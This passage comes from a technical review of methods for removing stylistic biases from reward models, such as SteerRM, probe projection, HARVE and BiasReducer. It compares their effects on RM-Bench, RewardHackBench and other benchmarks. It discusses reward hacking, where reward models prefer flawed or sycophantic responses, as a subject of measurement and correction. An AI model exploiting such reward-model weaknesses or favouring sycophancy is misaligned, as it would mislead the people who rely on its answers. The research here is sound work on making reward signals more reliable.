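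Normalisation can cause this. Llama models divide each hidden state by its overall size before passing it to a layer. If a large constant dominates the state, this division shrinks all the differences between responses that later layers receive.

Repeated subtraction would make the constant larger. A transformer layer adds its output to the incoming hidden state, so most of the Markdown signal at layer 3 is still present at layer 4. If $d_3$ and $d_4$ are both close to some vector $d$, subtracting at both layers removes about $2d$. Subtracting at all ten layers that SteerRM searches could remove up to about $10d$. Judging by the formula, Sun and colleagues measured each $d_\ell$ on the unedited model, so the later vectors wouldn't account for what the earlier subtractions had removed.

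This could even explain the reversal. Suppose plain text sits at 0 along the Markdown direction and a Markdown response at 1, and the edit subtracts 3 in total, moving them to −3 and −2. A later layer that responds to the absolute value of this coordinate would then respond more strongly to the plain text.

Subtraction also differs from SteerRM in that it shifts every response by the same amount. SteerRM suppresses an SAE feature by removing $z_j d_j$, which is zero when the feature is inactive, so it removes more from a response full of bold text than from a plain one. The collapse could therefore come from the source of the direction or from applying the same shift to every response.

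The published comparison includes only full-strength subtraction of the average difference, so it can't establish that a dictionary is necessary. Projecting the same average difference out of the same layers would isolate the dictionary's effect, because the edit would then depend on the response without using an SAE. Testing a weaker subtraction would also be informative.

### Projection at the last layer

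Fein and colleagues use projection. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, works on the last token's hidden state after the last layer, which is what the reward head reads. They build each direction, or probe, from examples with more of an attribute ($h^+$) and examples with less ($h^-$):

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\| \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \|}$$

They then subtract each response's component along every probe:

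$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\, p_k$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 in all but one of their experiments. To remove several preferences together, they first make the probes perpendicular, because overlapping probes would otherwise remove their common part twice. A developer can also make the edit once in the reward head's weights, so that scoring needs no extra computation.

When one probe direction is removed at full strength, the edited reward head $w'$ satisfies $w' \cdot (\bar h^+ - \bar h^-) = 0$, so the attribute has no average effect on the reward over the examples that define the probe. It can still raise the reward of some responses and lower that of others, as long as the effects cancel.

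For length, the examples are verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The table shows how often (%) each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, before and after the edit. The last column gives the difference that length makes, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
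| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

The same procedure reduced a preference for long answers in DeBERTa and a preference for short ones in the other four models. A length penalty can't do this, because someone has to decide in advance whether it should favor long or short answers. Projection removes the reward head's weight along the direction, whether that weight is positive or negative. The edit did little for the last model, where the change in verbose accuracy was not statistically significant. Removing the bias also didn't make DeBERTa accurate, since it scored slightly below chance on both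 kinds of answer after the edit.

On RewardBench 2, the edit cut the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07. In the other four models, the correlation was positive and rose slightly, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 in the Instruct model. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as a correction, since these models had penalised padding. This is plausible, because longer responses in a broad benchmark may be better. However, a developer who measured length bias only by this correlation would conclude that the edit had worsened the bias.

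### Tone, and the strength of the edit

The probe for uncertainty compares a plain answer with the same answer preceded by a stock expression of doubt. Before the edit, hedging the correct answers lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. After the edit, hedging them changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points.

Hedging still affects the edited models' scores, and the remaining preference is partly useful. Before the edit, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.8% of the general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark that it ranked correctly without any hedging, and on 98.7% of those it got wrong. After the edit, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%. Removing the general bias against hedging exposed a difference between the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The pattern isn't universal, since on mathematics questions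 the edited model still preferred the direct version 60.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The probe also worked to some extent on text unlike its template. Fein and colleagues took 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the edit changed which response won, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty of each response from 1 to 10. The responses that won after the edit averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those that won before it.

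In another experiment, they varied the strength of the removal. They added a low, medium or high confidence rating to answers and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, removing the rating directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing them at $\alpha = 1.5$ lowered it to 0.01. For the Instruct model, half strength raised it from 0.27 to 0.33 and full strength lowered it to 0.10. An edit that fails at full strength can therefore still help at half strength, a possibility that SteerRM's comparison does not rule out.

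The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% without the length direction, 70.1% without the uncertainty direction, and 69.3% with several directions removed together. Fein and colleagues describe the edits as not significantly worse than the baseline, but their test allows a loss of up to five points, so the averages are more informative. Apart from DeBERTa, the largest loss from the length edit in a single model was 1.9 points, in the Instruct model. Subtraction failed on six models, including this one, where it lowered RM-Bench Normal accuracy by 14.9 points. The comparison is loose because the two edits target different styles at different layers, but clearly a dictionary isn't always necessary to avoid heavy damage.

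A less obvious drawback is that removing a direction can change the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average lead of preferred over rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. Rankings don't depend on this scale, but reinforcement learning balances the reward against the KL penalty. With reward differences about a quarter as large, the same $\beta$ would restrain the chat model much more, so a developer would have to lower it.

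### Preferences that one direction doesn't capture

Fein and colleagues classify biases involving length, uncertainty and position in a list of options as low-complexity. A linear edit can largely remove these, although the position edit worked in only some of the models. They classify two others as high-complexity: sycophancy, here a preference for answers that agree with the user's suggestion, and a preference for text typical of a particular language model.

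For sycophancy, the probe compares agreeing with a suggested answer and disagreeing with it. On one set of questions, BigBench, removing the probe's direction from Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B reduced harmful agreement, where the model has the right answer and the user suggests a wrong one, from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced helpful agreement, where the model is wrong and the user is right, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the Instruct model, on mathematics questions, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

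The team checked the classification with a separate test, iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, projected out the direction it found, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance). For length in the Instruct model, removing one direction lowered AUC from 0.996 to 0.509, so a linear classifier could find almost nothing more. In the smallest Skywork model, AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which means that this model represents length along several directions.

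For sycophancy, the two groups were harmful and helpful agreement, and even the first classifier did poorly, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77. This suggests that the difficulty is in separating the two kinds of agreement rather than in finding agreement. The hidden state doesn't contain a clear linear signal for whether the agreement is justified, so an edit can only remove both kinds together.

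Formatting could pose the same problem. A list may deserve a higher reward in a how-to guide but not elsewhere, and removing a single list direction would affect all prompts alike. Fein and colleagues did not test Markdown, so their results don't show whether formatting behaves like length or like sycophancy.

The preference for text typical of a particular language model is weaker. For each reward model, the correlation between its scores and how typical a response was of a given language model averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across ten language models. The strongest correlation was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models favoured the Qwen model's style.

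### Removing several directions from the reward head

If a preference occupies several directions, an edit can remove them all. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing only the weights of the reward head, of which there are between 1,024 and 6,144 depending on the model. Its target is broader than style. The paper introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and a "hacked" one that looks equally good but has a particular flaw.

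The questions in 784 of the pairs come from law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce a flaw while keeping its length and structure. Some flaws are false statements, such as invented court cases. Others are closer to style, such as padding with legal jargon and "hedge stripping", which deletes words like "generally" and presents conclusions as certain. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the properly hedged answer higher than the stripped one only 21% of the time, and FsfairX did so only 40% of the time. The remaining 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, LLMBar.

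For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which the model does worst. It keeps only the training pairs on which the model prefers the hacked response, and averages the difference between hidden states over this set $F_k$:

$$v_k = \text{normalise}\Big( \sum_{i \in F_k} \big(h_i^{\text{hacked}} - h_i^{\text{good}}\big) \Big)$$

The directions $v_k$ overlap, so HARVE uses a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular axes that span the same space. With these axes as the columns of a matrix $U$, the edit is

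$$w' = w - \alpha\, U U^\top w$$

For any direction $v$ in that space, $w' \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)\, w \cdot v$. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ removes the reward head's sensitivity to the direction, and a higher strength reverses it, so the model penalizes what it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose a strength above 1 for all eight of their models. They used 2.5 for RM-Mistral, so a feature that used to add one point now subtracts one and a half.

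The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better response, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
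| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

These figures give average gains of 24.0 points on the targeted flaws and 5.3 on RM-Bench Hard. The paper's text reports gains of 21.1 and 2.4, and says that accuracy on the other flaws rose in all eight models, although it fell in three. Either way, the gains on the targeted flaws are large and come from very little data. The directions are based on an average of about nine pairs each, and some on only three.

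Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, did worse on the targeted flaws, by an average of 16.6 points for the better of two mixtures. But the fine-tuning was light, with fewer than 200 updates and a frozen reward head, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

HARVE may not remove style specifically. GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions of the legal answers in both the training and test pairs, so a direction from "good" to "hacked" may partly represent GPT-5-mini's way of rewriting. Penalizing that would also raise accuracy on the test pairs. The LLMBar pairs don't have this problem, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points on those that the benchmark classes as style over substance, where polished writing hides an error.

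The RM-Bench gains are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose each strength by balancing accuracy on the targeted flaws against performance on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench isn't an independent test. They also report only the Hard split. Strengths above 1 may have reversed the preference, especially in RM-Mistral, which accounts for about half of the total gain.

### Whether style and the rest of a flaw interact

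HARVE's hacking directions overlap with style. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good responses with the shortest quarter. Its average cosine similarity with the hacking directions was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it, and removed each separately. On the targeted flaws, removing the style part lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, removing the perpendicular part raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7.

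They conclude that hacking comes from directions that interact, because the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. But the reward is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so contributions from different directions can only add up. The extra gain can come from the accuracy metric, which counts only which response scores higher. Suppose a hacked response gains 0.7 points over a better response from style and 0.6 from something else, but loses 1.0 because its content is worse. It wins by 0.3. Removing 0.2 from both gains makes it lose by 0.1, but removing 0.2 from only one leaves it ahead by 0.1, so accuracy improves only with the full edit.

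The style direction is also imprecise. It comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it may partly represent which questions need long answers, as with CIRM's neurons. In the smaller InternLM2 model, removing it lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15.4 points, which suggests the direction contained information the model needed.

A pair fools the model precisely when $w \cdot (h^{\text{hacked}} - h^{\text{good}})$ is positive, so the average difference over such pairs must point towards the reward head, even if the errors have nothing in common. When Liu and colleagues used only these pairs, the average cosine between the hacking directions and the reward head rose from −0.05 to 0.24. They take this as evidence that the pairs isolate what the model wrongly rewards, but the selection alone would make the cosine positive. The gain on new pairs with the same flaws is better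 evidence that the directions capture something general.

### A separate edit for each named attribute

*BiasReducer*, which some of the same researchers released in September 2026, also edits only the reward head. It prepares one edit for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. It then chooses which edits to apply for each new set of responses.

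The first step is to measure the attributes inside the reward model. BiasReducer trains an encoder and decoder, similar to an SAE, on the difference $u$ between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses in a pair:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W u + b) \qquad \hat u = V z$$

TopK keeps the entries of $z$ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. In an ordinary SAE, any entry might end up representing length, or none might. BiasReducer assigns one entry to each attribute before training and adds three terms to the loss. The first ties the entry to natural differences, such as the difference in word count. The second uses controlled rewrites, such as a lengthened and a shortened version of a response, to set which direction means "more". The third collects changes common to all the rewrites, so that the encoder doesn't represent the rewriting model's general tendencies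 as an attribute. HARVE has no such safeguard against GPT-5-mini's tendencies.

This encoder is not very sparse. Half of its entries stay active by default, and when the team reduced this to a quarter, the gains on all three of their benchmarks shrank. Nor does the edit use the directions in the decoder, which worked far less well. Instead, BiasReducer uses the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's entry $z_a$ over the training responses:

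$$C_a = \text{Cov}(h, z_a)$$

It then removes part of the reward head along this direction:

$$w_a = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\, C_a$$

The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The covariance between the edited reward and the attribute is $w_a \cdot C_a = (1 - \lambda)\, w \cdot C_a$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is zero, so the edited reward has no linear correlation with the measured attribute over the training responses. Among all reward heads with zero covariance, this $w_a$ is the closest to the original.

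This is closely related to the probe that Fein and colleagues use. If an attribute is simply present or absent, and a fraction $q$ of the responses have it, then

$$\text{Cov}(h, z_a) = q(1 - q)\,(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-)$$

which points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages. The important difference is in the data. Fein and colleagues compare versions of the same answer, while BiasReducer computes its covariance over ordinary responses, in which style and quality may go together.

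Suppose that in the two-neuron model, style and content each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so good answers tend to have richer style. The covariance direction for style is then (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1). Projecting it out of the reward head changes the weight on style from 1 to −0.6 and the weight on content from 2 to 1.2. The edited reward is uncorrelated with style, but only because a penalty on style offsets the reward for the good content that accompanies it. If two answers have equally good content, the model now scores the plainer one higher. Estimating the direction from matched pairs would give (1, 1) and avoid the penalty.

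BiasReducer limits this damage by choosing $\lambda$ so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't fall by more than a set amount. A strong penalty on rich style would lower accuracy on pairs where people preferred the richer response, so this limit should rule out the worst cases.

### Choosing edits without preference labels

To choose edits for a new dataset $D$, BiasReducer needs the responses and their scores but not which response is better. It ranks the attributes in two ways:

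$$G_a = |\text{Cov}_D(w \cdot h, z_a)| \qquad I_a = \text{mean}_D\, |w_a \cdot h - w \cdot h|$$

BiasReducer ranks each attribute's edit on two measures and adds the ranks. The first measure is how strongly the original reward varies with the attribute, using the encoder's value before TopK. The second is how much the edit changes the rewards. BiasReducer-S applies the single best-ranked edit, and BiasReducer-M combines up to four. With a sample of 100 examples, the method made the same choice as with the full dataset in 89% of trials.

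An edit that lowered every reward by three points would score highly on the second measure, $I_a$, even though the shift would cancel in every comparison and leave the rankings unchanged. The choice of $\lambda$ has the same flaw because it also favours large changes in the reward. Measuring how much the edit changes the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt would avoid this problem, and it would also require no labels.

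The team tested both versions on five reward models. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after BiasReducer-M.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 → 66.9 | 22.9 → 39.7 | 73.9 → 75.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 → 54.1 | 36.2 → 43.6 | 70.1 → 78.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 → 55.4 | 20.3 → 56.1 | 63.2 → 76.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 → 63.9 | 50.7 → 69.6 | 57.8 → 63.7 |
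| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 → 63.9 | 34.1 → 45.2 | 70.1 → 74.7 |
| Average gain | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

Arena-StyleConflict is the set of human votes in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted response, and JudgeBiasBench is an existing benchmark of biases in models that evaluate text. BiasReducer-S gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Training the same reward models further with RRM, an earlier method for making them more robust, gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, although RRM beat both versions of BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench in two of the five models. According to *BiasReducer*, the edits also made chat models less wordy and sycophantic when the edited reward was used for selection or training.

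Choosing an edit for each dataset helped on two of the three benchmarks. A fixed edit for the attribute that did best on the held-out training pairs gained 6.6 points on RM-Bench Hard, slightly more than BiasReducer-S. On the other two benchmarks it gained 10.1 and 1.0 points, less than BiasReducer-S. Tuning the strength also helped on those two benchmarks but hurt on RM-Bench Hard. With $\lambda = 1$ for every attribute, which is ordinary projection, BiasReducer-S gained 7.7 points on RM-Bench Hard and 12.6 and 4.1 on the others. Most of the gain on RM-Bench Hard therefore doesn't depend on choosing an edit for each dataset or tuning its strength.

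Arena-StyleConflict has the same weakness as RM-Bench's Hard split, since a reward model that preferred plain, short text would score very well on it. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what guessing would score, and a moderate penalty on style could produce the same rise. Distinguishing neutrality from a new preference for plainness would require RM-Bench's Easy split and the opposite set of votes, in which people chose the longer or more heavily formatted response.

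## How much stylistic preference each edit removes and what it costs

Edits that clearly raise accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split usually lower it on the Easy split, and researchers disagree about whether that loss counts as damage. No published study appears to have compared a neuron edit and an SAE edit on the same reward model. SteerRM, which suppresses SAE features for Markdown, and CIRM, which holds style-related neurons at their medians, both have results for all three splits, but on different models. HARVE and BiasReducer have results only for the Hard split, and Fein and colleagues tested their projections on other data.

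### Whether lower Easy accuracy is damage

Sun and colleagues treat the fall in Easy accuracy as a sign of success, because a model that rewards style gets some Easy comparisons right for the wrong reason. Shinoda and colleagues call it a performance trade-off and present CIRM's small drops in Easy accuracy as an advantage over length corrections. *Patterning in Practice* makes the fall an explicit goal. Its main target for reweighting the training data is to raise the loss on Easy comparisons as much as it lowers the loss on Hard ones.

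Given the benchmark's design, a drop in Easy accuracy after an edit can be seen as a success. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 88.9% on Easy and 74.9% on Normal, so about 14 points of its Easy accuracy come from style, and an edit that works should remove some of them.

Removing a stylistic preference arguably damages a reward model because style carries information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that rewards rise with length when the extra tokens add real content, and concludes that part of the correlation between length and reward isn't spurious. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. RM-Bench's detailed answers also contain facts that its summaries omit, so preferring a detailed correct answer to a short incorrect one isn't purely stylistic.

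An edit that removes only a shortcut lowers Easy accuracy towards Normal accuracy without changing Normal accuracy, while an edit that damages the model's judgement of content lowers both, so Normal accuracy helps to distinguish the two.

### The published results side by side

The closest comparison between SteerRM and CIRM uses two reward models from the GRM series, both built on Gemma 2 2B but trained differently. The table shows changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points. Shinoda and colleagues' baselines are the length penalty and locally weighted regression (LWR), which correct the score without changing the model.

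| Reward model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama-based models (average) | SteerRM | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B-sftreg | SteerRM | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | CIRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | Length penalty | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | LWR | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 | +0.9 |
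| FsfairX | CIRM | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| FsfairX | LWR | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | −0.1 |

CIRM's changes are small in both models. In FsfairX, where it holds far fewer neurons, they are in the wrong direction and may also be noise. RM-Bench weights its four domains equally, so its 129 chat prompts count as much as its 529 mathematics prompts. If an edit changed the outcome of 5% of comparisons, and a prompt's three comparisons in a split moved together, the standard error of a change in Hard accuracy would be about 0.7 points. By that standard, CIRM's gain of 1.9 points on GRM is probably real, but modest. *Patterning in Practice* trained the same reward model with five random seeds and found that Hard accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

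The length penalty has higher overall accuracy than CIRM on both models, at 68.9% versus 68.6% on GRM and 73.0% versus 71.2% on FsfairX. It also took very little effort, because Shinoda and colleagues adopted the setting for both models from *RLHF Workflow* (2024). That report on training chat models in repeated rounds used the penalty in a preliminary study of filtering preference data.

LWR corrects much more strongly. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits the LWR curve of reward against length using a set fraction of the dataset around each length, weighting the nearest lengths most. On GRM, LWR nearly equalises the splits, with 69.5% on Easy and 67.0% on Hard. On FsfairX it overcorrects, with 59.6% on Easy and 80.1% on Hard, so the corrected scores favour plain, short answers.

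The overshoot may come from fitting a single curve to all of RM-Bench's answers. The code and mathematics answers are much longer than the safety answers, so such a curve would partly reflect differences between prompts. Subtracting it could then remove more than the model's preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Changes like these are safer to compare across papers than absolute scores, which can differ even for the same unedited model. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, report a Hard accuracy of 43.3% for the unedited FsfairX, while Shinoda and colleagues report 49.8% and the HARVE paper reports 50.5%. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but the 6.5-point gap between the first two figures is more than three times as large as CIRM's effect on GRM.

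### Separating style from content

Accuracy is an awkward measure of how much style an edit removes, because the same change in the scores moves accuracy more near 50% than near 90%. A better measure should separate the effect of correctness from the effect of style. In an example from Liu and colleagues, URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48, the same sentence with one wrong word 4.47, and a version with the wrong word and an extra clause 4.66. Correctness raised the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

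None of the papers makes the following calculation, which estimates these two quantities from published accuracies. Suppose that the correct response's lead over the incorrect one varies between comparisons according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When both responses have the same style, the average lead is the content margin $c$. A richer style adds a fixed style margin $s$ to a response's score. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

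$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c + s) \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c) \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c - s)$$

Converting the Easy and Hard accuracies back into normal quantiles gives both margins:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big] \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big]$$

For the unedited Skywork model, 88.9% corresponds to a quantile of 1.22 and 47.3% to −0.07, so the content margin is 0.58 and the style margin is 0.64. After SteerRM, the quantiles are 0.99 and 0.16, so the content margin is still 0.58 but the style margin falls to 0.41. The estimate doesn't use Normal accuracy, so Normal accuracy can serve as a check on it.

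| Reward model and method | Style margin | Change | Content margin | Normal, predicted (%) | Normal, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, SteerRM | 0.64 → 0.41 | −36% | 0.58 → 0.58 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 74.9 → 74.1 |
| GRM sftreg, SteerRM | 0.72 → 0.55 | −23% | 0.44 → 0.42 | 67.0 → 66.2 | 68.2 → 68.1 |
| GRM rewardmodel-ft, CIRM | 0.61 → 0.57 | −6% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 69.2 → 69.6 | 71.5 → 71.9 |
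| GRM rewardmodel-ft, length penalty | 0.61 → 0.48 | −21% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 69.2 → 69.6 | 71.5 → 71.6 |
| GRM rewardmodel-ft, LWR | 0.61 → 0.04 | −94% | 0.50 → 0.47 | 69.2 → 68.3 | 71.5 → 70.2 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 0.60 → 0.62 | +4% | 0.60 → 0.60 | 72.4 → 72.6 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 0.60 → 0.34 | −43% | 0.60 → 0.59 | 72.4 → 72.1 | 75.7 → 77.1 |
| FsfairX, LWR | 0.60 → −0.30 | reversed | 0.60 → 0.54 | 72.4 → 70.7 | 75.7 → 74.1 |

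The Skywork result supports Sun and colleagues' interpretation, because a smaller style margin, with no change in the content margin, accounts for both the 5.0-point Easy loss and the 9.2-point Hard gain. Across their six Llama-based models, the style margin fell by 24% to 44%, about a third on average. The content margin fell by 8% to 9% in QRM and the base-initialised model, the two models with the largest Normal losses, so the edit did some damage to both.

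The calculation also shows why a gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence of better judgement. A small change in margin flips many comparisons on Hard, where scores are near 50%, but few on Easy, where they are near 90%. Shrinking the style margin therefore raises the average of the three splits even if the model judges content as before.

The predicted Normal accuracy is 1 to 5 points too low in every row. This is most likely because the style margin varies, with a richer style helping some responses much more than others. That would add variation to the Easy and Hard comparisons but not to the Normal ones, which would make the content margin look smaller than it is. The predicted changes are more accurate than the predicted levels, and are within a point of the actual change in all rows but one.

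The exception is the length penalty on FsfairX, which raised Normal accuracy by 1.4 points although the calculation predicted a slight fall. RM-Bench matches answers by style but not by length. In the chat domain, detailed plain-text answers average 406 tokens when incorrect and 351 when correct, so a length penalty gives the correct answer a small advantage.

The style margin also combines length, Markdown and any content that a summary leaves out. Its ideal value may therefore be slightly above zero, in which case removing 94% of it is too much. The calculation also can't distinguish a length edit from a formatting edit, because RM-Bench's Markdown answers are longer than its plain-text ones (720 tokens against 500 in mathematics). Length may contribute more to the margin than formatting does. The training weights that *Patterning in Practice* derived from RM-Bench correlate with the difference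 in word count (−0.23), while their weaker correlations with lists and headers almost disappear among pairs of similar length.

### Why a weak edit seems to have no trade-off

On GRM, CIRM lowered Easy accuracy by 0.5 points and raised Hard accuracy by 1.9. By the formulas, another edit that removed 6% of the same model's style margin and changed nothing else would lower Easy accuracy by 0.8 points and raise Hard accuracy by 1.4. CIRM did slightly better, but it appears free of trade-offs mostly because it removes so little style.

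A fair comparison would vary the strength of each method on one reward model and compare the side effects where the style margins are equal. All four methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of neurons or features, the size of the penalty, or the share of the LWR curve to subtract. The published papers each report one main setting per model, and these settings were chosen in different ways.

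SteerRM removed 23% of the style margin in one GRM model, close to the 21% that the length penalty removed in the other. SteerRM raised the Hard score by 5.7 points and lowered the Easy score by 4.3, while the length penalty raised Hard by 5.6 and lowered Easy by 2.7. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that the penalty is better, but it also gives no sign that an internal edit lowers Easy scores less than subtracting a number for each character.

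The penalty's advantage may not extend to other reward models, such as the newer ones that Fein and colleagues found already penalise padding. Combining the penalty with SteerRM might work better than using either alone, since the penalty acts on length and SteerRM on Markdown, but neither team tried this.

### Strong edits, with and without damage

Sun and colleagues also applied the ten features they had found on Skywork to their other reward models. This edit was usually stronger than using each model's own features, and it shows more clearly what a strong edit can make worse. The table shows three of the five models, with the same calculated margins.

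| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style margin | Content margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | 0.45 → 0.07 | 0.54 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 0.91 → −0.10 | 0.49 → 0.21 |

SteerRM achieved its best result on URM, a relative of the Skywork model. The edit removed about 85% of the style margin and lowered Normal accuracy by only 1.1 points.

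Editing the same ten features in Tulu lowered Normal accuracy by 10.4 points and overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu relies on these features to judge clarity or structure. But Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, the largest gain from any of SteerRM's edits, so comparing those edits only on the Hard split would make this one look the most successful.

The Instruct model fits neither interpretation of an Easy loss. Its Easy accuracy fell by almost 15 points, more than a smaller style margin can explain, but its Normal accuracy hardly changed. The calculation predicts a Normal accuracy of 64.7%, but the actual figure is 75.7%. This pattern could arise if suppressing the features lowered the bonus for some formatted responses and turned it into a penalty for others. The model would then still judge content well when comparing two answers in the same style,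 but its comparisons between styles would be less predictable.

### Damage that the averages hide

An edit can do harm even when overall Normal accuracy is stable, because accuracy can fall sharply on one kind of prompt without changing the average much. In *Patterning in Practice*, retraining on reweighted data raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered overall Normal accuracy by only 1.5. But RM-Bench's safety prompts include 157 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On these, Normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points and Easy accuracy by 44.1.

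These prompts make up about 9% of the overall score, so the drop on them accounts for the whole 1.5-point fall, and the changes elsewhere cancel out. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Refusals tend to be short, so a reward model that has learned to score long responses lower starts to rank them above helpful answers.

This loss was largely avoidable. The team traced it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs and retrained, the Normal loss on the harmless prompts shrank from 16.8 points to 4.5, and the overall Hard gain stayed about the same, at 14.6 points.

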